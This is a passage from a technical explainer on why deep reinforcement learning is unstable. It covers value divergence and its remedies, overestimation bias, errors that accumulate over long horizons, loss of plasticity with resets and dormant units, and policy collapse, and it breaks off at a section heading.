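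Manek and Kolter built a three-state chain whose features can represent the true values almost perfectly. When 90% of the data came from one state, a penalty of about 0.063 made the error arbitrarily large. With other mixes of data, no penalty did better than estimating every value as zero. They calculated that, in this example, Zhang and colleagues' error bound allows an error about 2,000 times that of estimating zero.

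Emphatic TD, another remedy, reweights off-policy updates so that they look on-policy. It needs a second model to learn the weights. In one such algorithm, COF-PAC, adding a penalty to that model made accurate value estimates badly wrong.

The same patterns appeared in a neural network with three hidden units on a nine-state chain. Its error rose at a penalty of around 0.001 before falling again. Manek and Kolter still consider penalties reasonable, provided one tests strengths spanning several orders of magnitude.

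### Layer normalisation without a target network

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, split the instability into two parts. The off-policy part, shown in the two-state example, also affects linear approximators. The non-linear part comes from the network's curvature and can occur even in on-policy training.

Layer normalisation limits both. The two-state example diverges because the feature of s₂ is twice as large as that of s₁. If normalisation made the two features the same size, the target for s₁ would be 0.99w and w would shrink. A single feature would then be identical for both states, but the activations of a wide layer can still differ in direction. Gallici and colleagues proved that the non-linear part vanishes as the layer gets wider and that the off-policy part stays below a fixed limit, whatever the data. A modest penalty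 on the last layer's weights removes what remains.

On Baird's example, most of the improvement came from layer normalisation, which needed only a small penalty alongside it. The penalty alone made little difference. In all the other tests, normalisation was enough without the penalty.

PQN is a version of Q-learning that has no target network or large replay buffer and collects data from many copies of the environment at once. It matched Rainbow's median score on 57 Atari games about 50 times faster, though it used somewhat more experience. Normalisation clearly improved its scores. But PQN also uses multi-step returns and fresh data from nearly the current policy, which both weaken the triad, so the Atari result does not show that normalisation would be enough to prevent divergence with DQN's old data and one-step targets.

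### Which theorems reach neural networks

| Result | Approximator | Off-policy data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins and Dayan | Table | Yes | The agent keeps trying every action in every state |
| Tsitsiklis and Van Roy | Linear | No | Fixed policy |
| Gradient TD | Linear, with some extensions to non-linear | Yes | A second set of parameters that learns faster |
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear | Yes | Ridge penalty, small features, capped parameters |
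| Fellows and colleagues | Neural networks included | Yes | Parameters stay in a region where fitting a frozen target is stable |
| Gallici and colleagues | Wide networks with layer normalisation | Yes | Smooth activation functions, capped parameters, penalty on the last layer |

The last two results come closest to practice, but their conditions are hard to check. Fellows and colleagues assume that the loss curves upwards throughout the region, which may not be true for a neural network. With a constant step size, they prove convergence only to within some distance of the solution. Gallici and colleagues prove that some finite width is enough but don't specify that width, and their smoothness condition excludes ReLU, one of the most common activation functions.

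Both proofs also apply only to evaluating a fixed policy, whereas in Q-learning the greedy policy changes as the estimates change. They prove convergence only to a point where the average update is zero. With off-policy training, the values at that point can still be badly wrong, as in Manek and Kolter's chain.

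## Overestimated values and errors that add up over long tasks

Value estimates that never diverge can still be wrong enough to produce a bad policy. Chance errors can make a worthless action look better than a good one, and small errors at each step of a long task can add up to a large error in the value estimated at its start.

### The maximum of noisy estimates

Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average, because it tends to be one with a positive error. Q-learning uses this maximum in its target. The resulting upward error is called maximisation bias, and it equals the expected maximum of the estimates minus the maximum of the true values.

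Bootstrapping passes the bias back from state to state. If every state is like this one, the bias b settles where b = γ(b + 1.54). With γ = 0.99, b is about 152, although every true value is 0. This growth has a limit, unlike the divergence that the deadly triad can cause. A value table trained on noisy rewards has the same bias until its estimates converge.

Overestimation can change how the actions rank if it raises some values more than others, though a bias that raised all values equally would do no harm. Suppose the agent can either end the episode with a reward of 0.5 or move to the ten-action state. Its estimate for the move averages 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52, so it usually prefers the move, which is worth nothing.

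Noise is only one possible cause of overestimated values. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if all actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates average to zero without all being zero, the highest estimate is always too high. They also fitted polynomials to exact, noise-free values at a few sampled states. A more flexible polynomial matched every sampled point but made larger errors between them and overestimated the values more.

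### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and updates one of them at random after each step. When it updates Q₁, the target is

r + γ Q₂(s′, the action with the highest Q₁ in s′)

In the ten-action state, Q₁ still picks an action whose value it overestimates, but Q₂'s error is independent of that choice, so Q₂'s estimate of that action's value averages 0.

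When the actions differ in value, the method underestimates the highest true value. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, again with unit Gaussian errors. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20. Q₁ picks the worse action 24% of the time, so the evaluation by Q₂ averages 0.76.

Double DQN applies the idea to deep networks with almost no extra computation. The current network chooses the next action, and DQN's existing frozen copy evaluates it. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores dropped as its estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN learned much more stably. Across the games, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human level. Some scores fell, such as Centipede's, from 63% to 21%. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating the game's values.

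The frozen copy is an older version of the same network, so the two share many of their errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, compared Double DQN's predictions with the returns it achieved and found overestimation in all 57 games except Montezuma's Revenge. They then trained two Q-functions with shared hidden layers, each evaluating the actions the other chose. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and raised the aggregate score by 31%.

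Completely separate networks reduced the estimates further, often to below the true values, but raised the score by only 23%. Also giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again and substantially hurt performance. Less biased estimates therefore do not guarantee better play, because making the networks more independent also stops them from sharing features or training data.

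### The smaller of two critics

In an actor-critic method for continuous actions, the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates, even though the method takes no explicit maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured clear overestimation in DDPG, one such method, on two simulated walking tasks. Double DQN's remedy hardly helped, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and frozen networks are nearly the same.

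TD3 trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two estimates in the target. It also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the target action so that the actor cannot exploit a narrow peak in the critic. SAC also uses the lower of two estimates.

The rule can push estimates too low. If an action's true value is 0 and two independent estimates of it have unit Gaussian errors, the smaller estimate averages −0.56. An error of that size at every backup would leave values about 56 too low with γ = 0.99. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates spread less. Later work, such as *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021), treats underestimation as a problem to correct.

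Removing the rule from TD3 cut the average return from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 4,565 to 2,579 on the two-legged Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the return rose slightly without it, from 9,533 to 9,793.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that collects its own data can correct an overestimated action value by trying the action and seeing the result. Offline reinforcement learning is useful when trial and error would be slow or dangerous, but it trains only on a fixed dataset, so it can't correct overestimates this way.

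Suppose the dataset contains only the action "left" in some state, followed by a reward of 0 and the end of the episode. The network also outputs a value for "right", which the data doesn't constrain. If that value happens to be 3, every transition into this state gets a target of at least 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. An online agent would go right and learn the true value. Offline, the estimate of 3 can persist and spread to earlier states.

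Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They trained DDPG offline on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

- a million varied steps that another DDPG agent took with heavy random noise
- the data of a second agent as it learned, with both agents training on the same transitions
- a million steps from an expert

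The offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The shared-data case is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one could test its mistakes in the environment. With expert data, the offline agent soon chose actions the expert never took, because the critic gave them higher values. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also reports that, on Atari, existing methods trained on a fixed dataset did worse than the policy that collected it, and that the strongest methods had stable value estimates.

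Importance ratios cannot fix this, because reweighting the data cannot supply actions that are missing from it. The remedies keep the policy or the critic close to the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset, adjusts the proposals slightly, and lets the Q network choose only among them. They proved that, in deterministic tasks with values stored in a table, a restriction of this kind gives a policy at least as good as the one that collected the data, starting from any state in the dataset.

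Behaviour regularisation adds a penalty to the actor's objective. SAC+BC, for example, maximises the critic's estimate minus α times the squared distance between the actor's action and the logged one. If the critic's estimate wrongly rises by 1 per unit of action, the actor moves away from the data by 1/(2α), which is 0.05 for α = 10 and 5 for α = 0.1. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tuned α separately for each task, and the chosen values ranged from 0.1 to 10.

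Conservative methods change the critic. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds this term to the loss:

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged action)

With estimates of 0 for "left" and 3 for "right", the penalty's gradient pushes "right" down and "left" up, each with a strength of 0.95. The penalty treats an overrated action the same as a good one missing from the data, so it may also discourage real improvements.

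### How one-step errors add up

Even an agent with complete data and no maximisation bias can get long tasks wrong. Suppose a fixed policy takes H steps to the end of a task, with no discounting. Q₀ is the estimate at the start, Q₁ the estimate one step later, and T₀ and T₁ are the true values. Let e₀ be the amount by which Q₀ exceeds its one-step target:

e₀ = Q₀ − (r₁ + Q₁)

The true values satisfy T₀ = r₁ + T₁ exactly. Subtracting this from Q₀ = r₁ + Q₁ + e₀ gives

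Q₀ − T₀ = e₀ + (Q₁ − T₁)

The error at the start is the first one-step error plus the value error one step later. Applying the same equation at every later step gives

Q₀ − T₀ = e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H₋₁

This holds for any critic at any point in training. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger had derived a discounted version for TD3.

Training makes the individual one-step errors small, and the TD loss L is the average of their squares. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show what this implies for the sum. If the errors average zero and are nearly independent, the typical error at the start is √(H × L). If they all have the same sign, it grows in proportion to H. With a loss of 0.01, a typical one-step error is 0.1:

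| Steps to the end | Independent errors | Errors of the same sign | Independent errors, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.71 |

Networks with the same low training loss can therefore have very different value errors. Discounting limits how much these errors add up, but it also makes the agent give almost no weight to distant outcomes. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004.

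Errors do not always build up like this, because errors at neighbouring steps can cancel. A table of values trained until it converges exactly has no one-step errors to add. A network usually still has some, because it has limited capacity, trains for a limited time and learns from targets computed by a frozen copy of itself that lags behind.

### The price of longer targets

Multi-step returns over n steps reduce the number of links in the chain from H to H/n, but they inherit any mistakes among the n − 1 logged actions that follow the first. Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula for the squared error at the start:

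(H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

Here A is the average advantage of the logged actions, which is negative when they are worse than the policy's own. For H = 10,000 and a loss of 0.01, the formula gives these errors:

| Length of target | Logged actions as good as the policy's | Average loss of 0.0001 per logged action | Average loss of 0.01 per logged action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
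| 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 90 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.4 | 99 |

Long targets improve results greatly when the data is near-perfect but make them much worse when it is mediocre. A single dataset usually contains both good and bad stretches, sometimes within one episode, so a fixed target length is too short in some places and too long in others.

### One-step and 64-step targets on a combination lock

Park and colleagues tested how errors accumulate on a task they call the combination lock. It has H states in a line and two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step costs 1 until the agent reaches the end. The correct action in each state is set at random, so the agent has to memorise all H of them.

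In one experiment, DQN was trained with one-step and with 64-step targets on combination-lock tasks of 256 to 4,096 states. Each method's dataset covered every state and action evenly, which rules out extrapolation error. Both methods used double Q-learning, so the comparison does not depend on the plain maximum in standard Q-learning targets.

The success rate of the one-step version fell faster than that of the 64-step version as the lock got longer. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger errors against the true values. These errors grew with distance from the end, as the sum predicts. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the frozen copy gave little or no improvement.

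However, the dataset suited the longer targets. Each 64-step segment consisted entirely of correct actions or entirely of wrong ones, so a segment that began with a correct action never included a mistake.

### A billion transitions on four robot tasks

In their main experiments, Park and colleagues trained simulated robots offline to reach given goals. In one task, a robot arm moves eight cubes. In two others, it solves puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid crosses a giant maze. The datasets ranged from one million to one billion transitions. To remove other difficulties, the team gave the agents exact positions instead of images and left out goals unlike anything in the data.

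None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, and none succeeded with the eight cubes. More data often did not help. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC reached 19% with 10 million transitions and 16% with a billion, because it solved only one of the five test goals. The same methods, trained on data from the same scripts, generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the data and the code were probably sound.

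Enlarging SAC+BC's networks to 591 million parameters improved some results but did not solve the cube task, and training took eight days. The team also tried transformers, ten Q networks instead of two, smaller learning rates and other changes. Weight decay, larger batches and training for five times as long helped in the maze but not on the other three tasks.

Shortening the horizon changed the results much more. Park and colleagues distinguish the value horizon, the number of bootstrapping steps, from the policy horizon, the difficulty of choosing the next action for a distant goal. Their method, SHARSA, shortens both. A high-level policy trained to imitate the data generates 32 possible subgoals, each 25 or 50 steps ahead, and a value network trained with multi-step Sarsa scores them. A low-level policy, also trained by imitation, chooses actions to reach the highest-scoring subgoal.

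These are the success rates with a billion transitions. The maze figures come from earlier in training, after one million updates instead of about five million.

| Task | SAC+BC | SAC+BC with multi-step targets | Two-level imitation, no value network | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Humanoid maze | 5% | 82% | 19% | 48% |

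SAC+BC with multi-step targets differs from plain SAC+BC only in the length of its targets, so its gains on the puzzles and the maze are the clearest evidence that value errors accumulate. The cube task seems to be limited by something else. Longer targets did not help there, while imitation with subgoals and no value network did slightly better than SHARSA. SHARSA's score on the cubes also fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion.

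### Deciding the length at every step

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), which chooses the length of each target automatically. HQL samples N actions from a policy that imitates the data. It extends the target through the next logged action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of the N samples. Otherwise it bootstraps there, as a one-step target would.

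Suppose the next reward is 0, there is no discounting, and the critic estimates a value of 5 for both the next state and the logged action taken there. If the value of that action calculated from later rewards and estimates in the episode is 8, the target is 8 when the gate is open and 5 when it is closed.

Xu and colleagues used the combination lock again and, in some tests, replaced some of the later actions in each 64-step segment with wrong ones. With clean data, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. The 64-step version avoided that growth but became inaccurate as soon as any segments contained wrong actions. With wrong actions in the data, HQL had the lowest error at every lock length.

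On six groups of robot tasks, HQL succeeded 74% of the time after one million offline updates and then one million steps of online training. The best fixed-length method, which used 8-step targets, reached 49%. An otherwise identical version of HQL without the gate did worst on average. HQL averaged only 40% before the online phase, so much of its success depended on collecting new data. A version that chooses 25 actions at a time reached 82% on eight longer tasks, compared with 53% for 100-step targets, but with only one run per task.

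The gate rarely extended a target far. About 77% of HQL's targets covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six. The average was therefore about 1.3 to 1.5 steps, which would reduce the accumulated error by less than a fifth under the square-root rule, so shorter chains alone do not explain the gains on the robot tasks. The gate may also help because it opens for actions the critic values highly, which are the ones the critic is most likely to overestimate, and replaces the critic's estimate with what actually followed. But the gate relies on the critic's ranking, so it can open in the wrong places if the critic ranks actions badly.

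### A limit of Q-learning or of current methods

Park and colleagues suspect that the horizon is a fundamental obstacle to scaling this kind of learning. They point to the many changes that failed and to CRL, a contrastive method that does not bootstrap. In the billion-transition runs of the humanoid maze, CRL reached 62% against 5% for SAC+BC, although its results varied widely between runs. On the two puzzles it did about as badly as the others, so bootstrapping cannot be the only problem.

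They also acknowledge that one-step learning might succeed with a much larger network and a very low learning rate, and that theoretical work suggests the horizon problem is solvable in principle. Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning with a table has no such limit, given enough data. HQL bootstraps and learns from off-policy data, but it stayed accurate on locks where one-step learning failed.

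Any critic's error at the start of a task is the sum of its one-step errors, whose size depends on the network, the data and the training. To keep that sum below 1 over H steps, the TD loss has to stay below about 1/H if the errors are independent, or 0.01 for 100 steps and 0.0001 for 10,000. If the errors share a sign, the loss has to stay below 1/H², or 0.00000001 for 10,000 steps. Nobody has yet shown that a deep network can reach such losses on long tasks with reasonable resources, and the lock experiments suggest that adding parameters or lowering the learning rate is not enough.

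## Networks that lose the ability to learn

A critic's one-step errors can also stay large because the network has become worse at reducing them. Plasticity is a network's ability to fit new targets, and plasticity loss is the decline of that ability as training goes on. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, measure it with a short test. They add a random number between −1 and 1 to each of the network's current outputs, train the network to produce the altered outputs for a fixed number of steps, and compute

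plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

If the loss starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. If it falls only to 0.45, plasticity is 0.1.

A network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn, without diverging. Its value estimates may look plausible, but training hardly changes them when the targets change. Plasticity loss differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network performs poorly on old examples after training on new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model or worse. The tasks did not get harder, and each test covered only the current pair, so neither difficulty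 nor forgetting explains the decline.

A reward curve can flatten because the policy has converged or because the network has lost the ability to learn. Training a fresh network on the same data can distinguish the two cases. If the fresh network does better, the old network was limiting performance.

### Why reinforcement learning invites it

In reinforcement learning, the network has to keep adapting because the bootstrapped targets and the data that the policy collects both change during training, whereas in supervised learning the correct output for an input usually stays the same.

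Replay adds a bias towards early data. Suppose a buffer keeps every transition and training draws 256 of them uniformly at each step. Over T steps, the transition from step t is used about 256 × ln(T/t) times. In a run of a million steps, that is about 1,770 times for a transition from step 1,000 and 177 times for one from step 500,000. The agent therefore trains most often on the transitions it collected when its policy was close to random. Raising the replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per environment step, increases both counts proportionally.

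### Primacy bias and periodic resets

Deep reinforcement learning agents can overfit their early experience in a way that damages later learning. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) calls this tendency "primacy bias". In the paper's most extreme test, a SAC agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 transitions and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. Almost a million steps later, it had not recovered.

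The second test was closer to normal practice. A SAC agent with nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new, randomly initialised agent given the same replay buffer learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the first agent had collected good enough data but could not learn from it.

To fix this, they reinitialised some or all of each network at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer. The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs, for the best settings of each version. SPR is derived from Rainbow, and DrQ learns to control robots from images. Atari scores are scaled so that human performance is 1.

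| Agent | What the reset replaced | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All layers, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most at high replay ratios, and with 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. They made no real difference on a running task that SAC already solved.

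Resets also rescued some runs in which the value estimates had diverged, so a gain from resetting does not prove that plasticity loss was the problem. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite 2024 work that attributes primacy bias to early divergence of the Q-values. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that research has moved from explanations based on early overfitting towards ones that can be measured inside the network. Nobody has established a single cause, and Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues note in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that most proposed explanations have counterexamples.

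### Units that stop responding

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a unit's input is negative for every state in the data, its output and gradient are both 0, so its incoming weights stop changing.

In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each unit by dividing its average absolute output by the average for its layer, and call the unit dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. In a layer of four units with average absolute outputs of 0, 0.1, 1 and 2.9, the layer average is 1, so the first two units are dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

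In DQN agents, the share of dormant units rose throughout training. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier. Dormant units became rarer when the labels stayed fixed, but their number jumped each time the team shuffled the labels. The number also rose in offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset never changes, and fell when the team replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing data.

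Most dormant units stayed dormant, and removing them did not hurt the agent, so the network had in effect shrunk. A network with many dormant units was worse than a randomly initialized one at learning to copy a good agent, though earlier training had also changed the network in other ways.

The best evidence that dormant units do harm comes from reviving them. The ReDo method gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, which hardly changes the network's output. On 17 Atari games, with four times DQN's usual number of updates, ReDo outperformed both periodic resets of one layer and a penalty on large weights. Recycling random units or the most active ones instead caused performance to collapse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) also treats dead units as one cause of lost plasticity, because methods that keep units alive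 reduce the loss.

Dead units only partly explain why networks lose the ability to learn. In supervised tests, *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between the share of dead units and final accuracy, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) shows that the correlation between inactive units and plasticity can be positive or negative, depending on how the task gives rewards.

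### Growing weights and falling rank

Dohare and colleagues also trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk for 50 million steps. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant failed in every episode. Most units had become dormant, the weights had grown steadily, and the units' outputs had become less diverse. Because all three changes happened together, this run alone is not enough to determine which of them contributed to the collapse.

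An L2 (ridge) penalty on the weights reduced the decline in plasticity. This suggests that weight growth contributes to the decline, but the penalty can also have other effects. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) reports that a deep network with no non-linear units kept its plasticity while its weights grew, so weight growth alone is not enough to cause a loss of plasticity.

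Feature rank measures how many independent directions the outputs of a layer span. One version, the effective rank, is 4 when four directions are equally strong, and about 1.2 when one of them has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each. A low rank means that the inputs to the next layer lie mostly along a few directions.

But a high rank does not guarantee plasticity. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) constructed a network whose features span all but two of the possible directions, for example 98 out of 100, and chose a target that lies entirely in the missing two. The gradient is exactly 0, so the network never learns. A wide enough random network, by contrast, almost certainly removes most of the loss in one step.

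They also tested how well these measurements predict learning. Given two saved copies of a network, they used each measurement to predict which copy would reduce its loss by the larger fraction in one gradient step. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measurement | Slowly changing regression | Digits with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active units | 67% | 35% |
| Effective rank of the features | 70% | 86% |
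| Rank of the curvature matrix | 73% | 82% |
| Optimisation readiness | 99% | 91% |

Optimisation readiness, a measure the paper introduces, multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its reliability across batches. This comes close to measuring directly how much the next training step will help, so it can predict plasticity loss but doesn't explain it. Both tasks were supervised.

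### Sharper curvature and a narrowing policy

Curvature describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. In a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, gradient descent overshoots further at every step once the step size exceeds 2/λ, so a step size of 0.1 is too large when λ exceeds 20. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* gives some evidence that changes in the shape of the loss cause plasticity loss. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that no earlier explanation covered all its test problems, and instead proposes that networks lose plasticity because the loss surface becomes flat in too many directions.

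In October 2026, Grieco and colleagues traced both patterns in PPO to the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian policy. A typical action a lies about σ from the mean μ, so the term (a − μ)/σ² in the policy gradient is about 1/σ in size. They proved that, under some conditions, the gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ and the sharpest curvature at least as fast as 1/σ², while the number of strongly curved directions falls. They checked this on a simulated robot arm by resetting σ every 500 iterations, and measured exponents of slightly above 1 for the gradient and about 2 for the sharpest curvature.

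PPO usually shrinks σ as it trains. Grieco and colleagues used a version of Dohare's ant task in which the floor's friction changes every 2 million steps. Standard PPO collapsed, while PPO with a specially tuned optimiser and an L2 penalty earned a reward of about 4,000. They then trained standard PPO without the penalty but forced σ to follow the same path as in the L2 runs, and it earned about the same reward as those runs. Shrinking the learning rate in proportion to σ² also prevented the collapse, but the reward stayed only slightly above 2,000.

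The experiment changed σ directly, so the result is causal evidence. It also suggests that much of the apparent damage to the network on this task came from a policy that had stopped exploring. This explanation cannot apply to DQN, which has no σ.

### New data that hardly count

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, trace part of the problem to the replay buffer. After k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of the data. If the network has already fitted the older data, their gradient is 0, and the total gradient is 1/k times the gradient on the new episode, plus a term for changes in the targets. Without changes in the targets, the gradient from a new episode is ten times smaller after 1,000 episodes than after 100.

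Their remedy, published in April 2026, samples recent transitions more often. A transition's weight decreases linearly with age until it reaches a minimum. On a simulated running humanoid, this improved SAC's score by 17% to 30%, with the largest gain at the most updates per step. Giving more weight to old data instead made the gradients and scores worse.

The 1/k result is exact only when the targets are fixed, and bootstrapped targets usually change. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale small gradients, so a smaller gradient does not necessarily lead to smaller steps. The experiments show that recent data help, but not that the shrinking gradient is the main reason.

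### Noise, resets and layer normalisation

Bordne and Biedenkapp added random noise to the observations or actions of SAC agents on three simulated robots. They expected resets to help more as the noise grew, because replay repeats the noise in early transitions many times. With noisy observations, resets did help more on average as the noise grew, and the gains came from the two harder tasks, a running four-legged robot and a walking humanoid. On the easiest task, a two-legged runner, neither resets nor layer normalisation helped, and noise left the critics more plastic on average.

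Resets alone worked better than resets combined with layer normalisation at all three levels of observation noise, but the combination worked better with noisy actions. Layer normalisation mainly prevented divergence, and networks that used it still slowly lost plasticity, even between resets. In Dohare's supervised experiments, normalisation had increased plasticity loss.

At the highest observation noise, the four-legged robot's Q-values diverged under plain SAC and did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that the main problem in the hardest settings is unstable value learning rather than gradual plasticity loss. The humanoid's values did not diverge, and at that noise level all four methods scored about the same. With three tasks and five runs per setting, the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

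### What the remedies cost

A reset discards the trained policy along with the damage. Nikishin and colleagues found that SAC usually recovered within a few thousand steps at 32 updates per step, but recovery is slower with fewer updates per step. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) compared methods at one update per step in *AltNet*. On a simulated cheetah, SAC's average return over training was 616 without resets and 530 with them. On a four-legged robot, resets raised the average from 377 to 568, but performance still dropped after each one. A real robot could fall or break something during such a drop.

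AltNet avoids this with two networks. One acts while the other learns from the shared buffer. At each reset, they swap roles and the network that was acting starts again from random weights, so an untrained network never controls the agent after a swap. AltNet averaged 658 and 619 on the same two tasks. The second network adds computation, although halving the total number of parameters to match SAC made little difference. AltNet also needs a large buffer, and its returns fell when the buffer held 400,000 transitions instead of a million.

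PPO has no replay buffer from which a reset network could relearn, and in AltNet's tests ordinary resets made its performance collapse. Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues proposed, is gentler because at each step it reinitialises only a tiny fraction of the least-used units. It kept the ant walking when combined with a slight L2 penalty, but without the penalty it was very sensitive to its settings. A strong penalty also caused problems, because very small weights kept the agent from committing to good behaviour. Grieco and colleagues also found that, with the random noise in the final policies switched off, policies trained with continual backpropagation earned about 20% less than those trained with the L2 penalty alone.

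Each ReDo intervention disrupts training less than a reset does, but it requires choosing a threshold, and some units stay dormant. Resets also have to continue during training to maintain performance. When Maheshwari and colleagues stopped them after 400,000 steps, performance declined, even though the agent kept its full replay buffer.

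## Sudden collapse of the policy, and results that vary between runs

A network usually loses plasticity gradually, but an agent can also lose a good policy within a few updates. Policy collapse is a sudden fall in reward that further training does not reverse. Reward curves always fluctuate, so a study needs a threshold for collapse. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires the reward to drop more than two standard deviations below its earlier level and stay there for 100 steps.

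A diverging critic or a loss of plasticity, as in Dohare's ant experiment, can ruin a policy. But a policy can also collapse when the critic is accurate and the network can still learn, because the policy collects its own training data.

### Why a bad update is hard to undo

A bad update in reinforcement learning also affects the next batch of data, because the damaged policy collects it. In supervised learning the dataset is unchanged, so the next batch can correct the error. In Nota and Thomas's two-state task, the good action in the first state leads to the second state, where the good action earns a reward of 1. A policy that picks each good action 99% of the time succeeds in 98% of episodes. If one oversized update cuts both probabilities to 1%, the agent succeeds about once in 10,000 episodes. With batches of 1,000 episodes, about nine batches in ten then contain no reward, and REINFORCE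 without a baseline makes no update from them. A replay buffer would still contain the earlier successes, but on-policy methods discard them.

A nearly deterministic policy also learns slowly from the data it does get, because the softmax gradient contains the factor π(1 − π). If an update raises the worse action's probability to 99.9%, this factor is about 0.001, which is 1/250 of its value at 50%. If the better action earns 1 more than the other, then with exact gradients and a step size of 1, the policy needs about 500 updates to bring the better action back to 50%. It would need only 8 if that action's probability had fallen to 10%. A single update can cause this collapse, as in the bandit with rewards of 101 and 100.

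Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in a policy's entropy towards zero before the policy has found the best behaviour. With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 nats when they are equally likely and 0.008 nats when one has probability 0.999. The reward need not fall, because the policy may settle on something fairly good, but the agent stops exploring and has little chance of finding anything better.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, observed both kinds of collapse in a four-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on maths problems without the correct answers, rewarding each answer that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. Entropy dropped sharply early on. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 61.5% to 79.2% at the best checkpoint, then fell to 47.5%. Sampling more answers per problem only delayed the fall. They prevented it by taking some of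 the votes from a slowly updated copy of the model, much as a target network supplies stable targets, and by discarding answers with unusually low entropy. With these changes, the final accuracy was 79.75%. The policy produced its own rewards as well as its own data, so this setup is probably more fragile than training on verified answers.

### A ten-step spike in the learning rate
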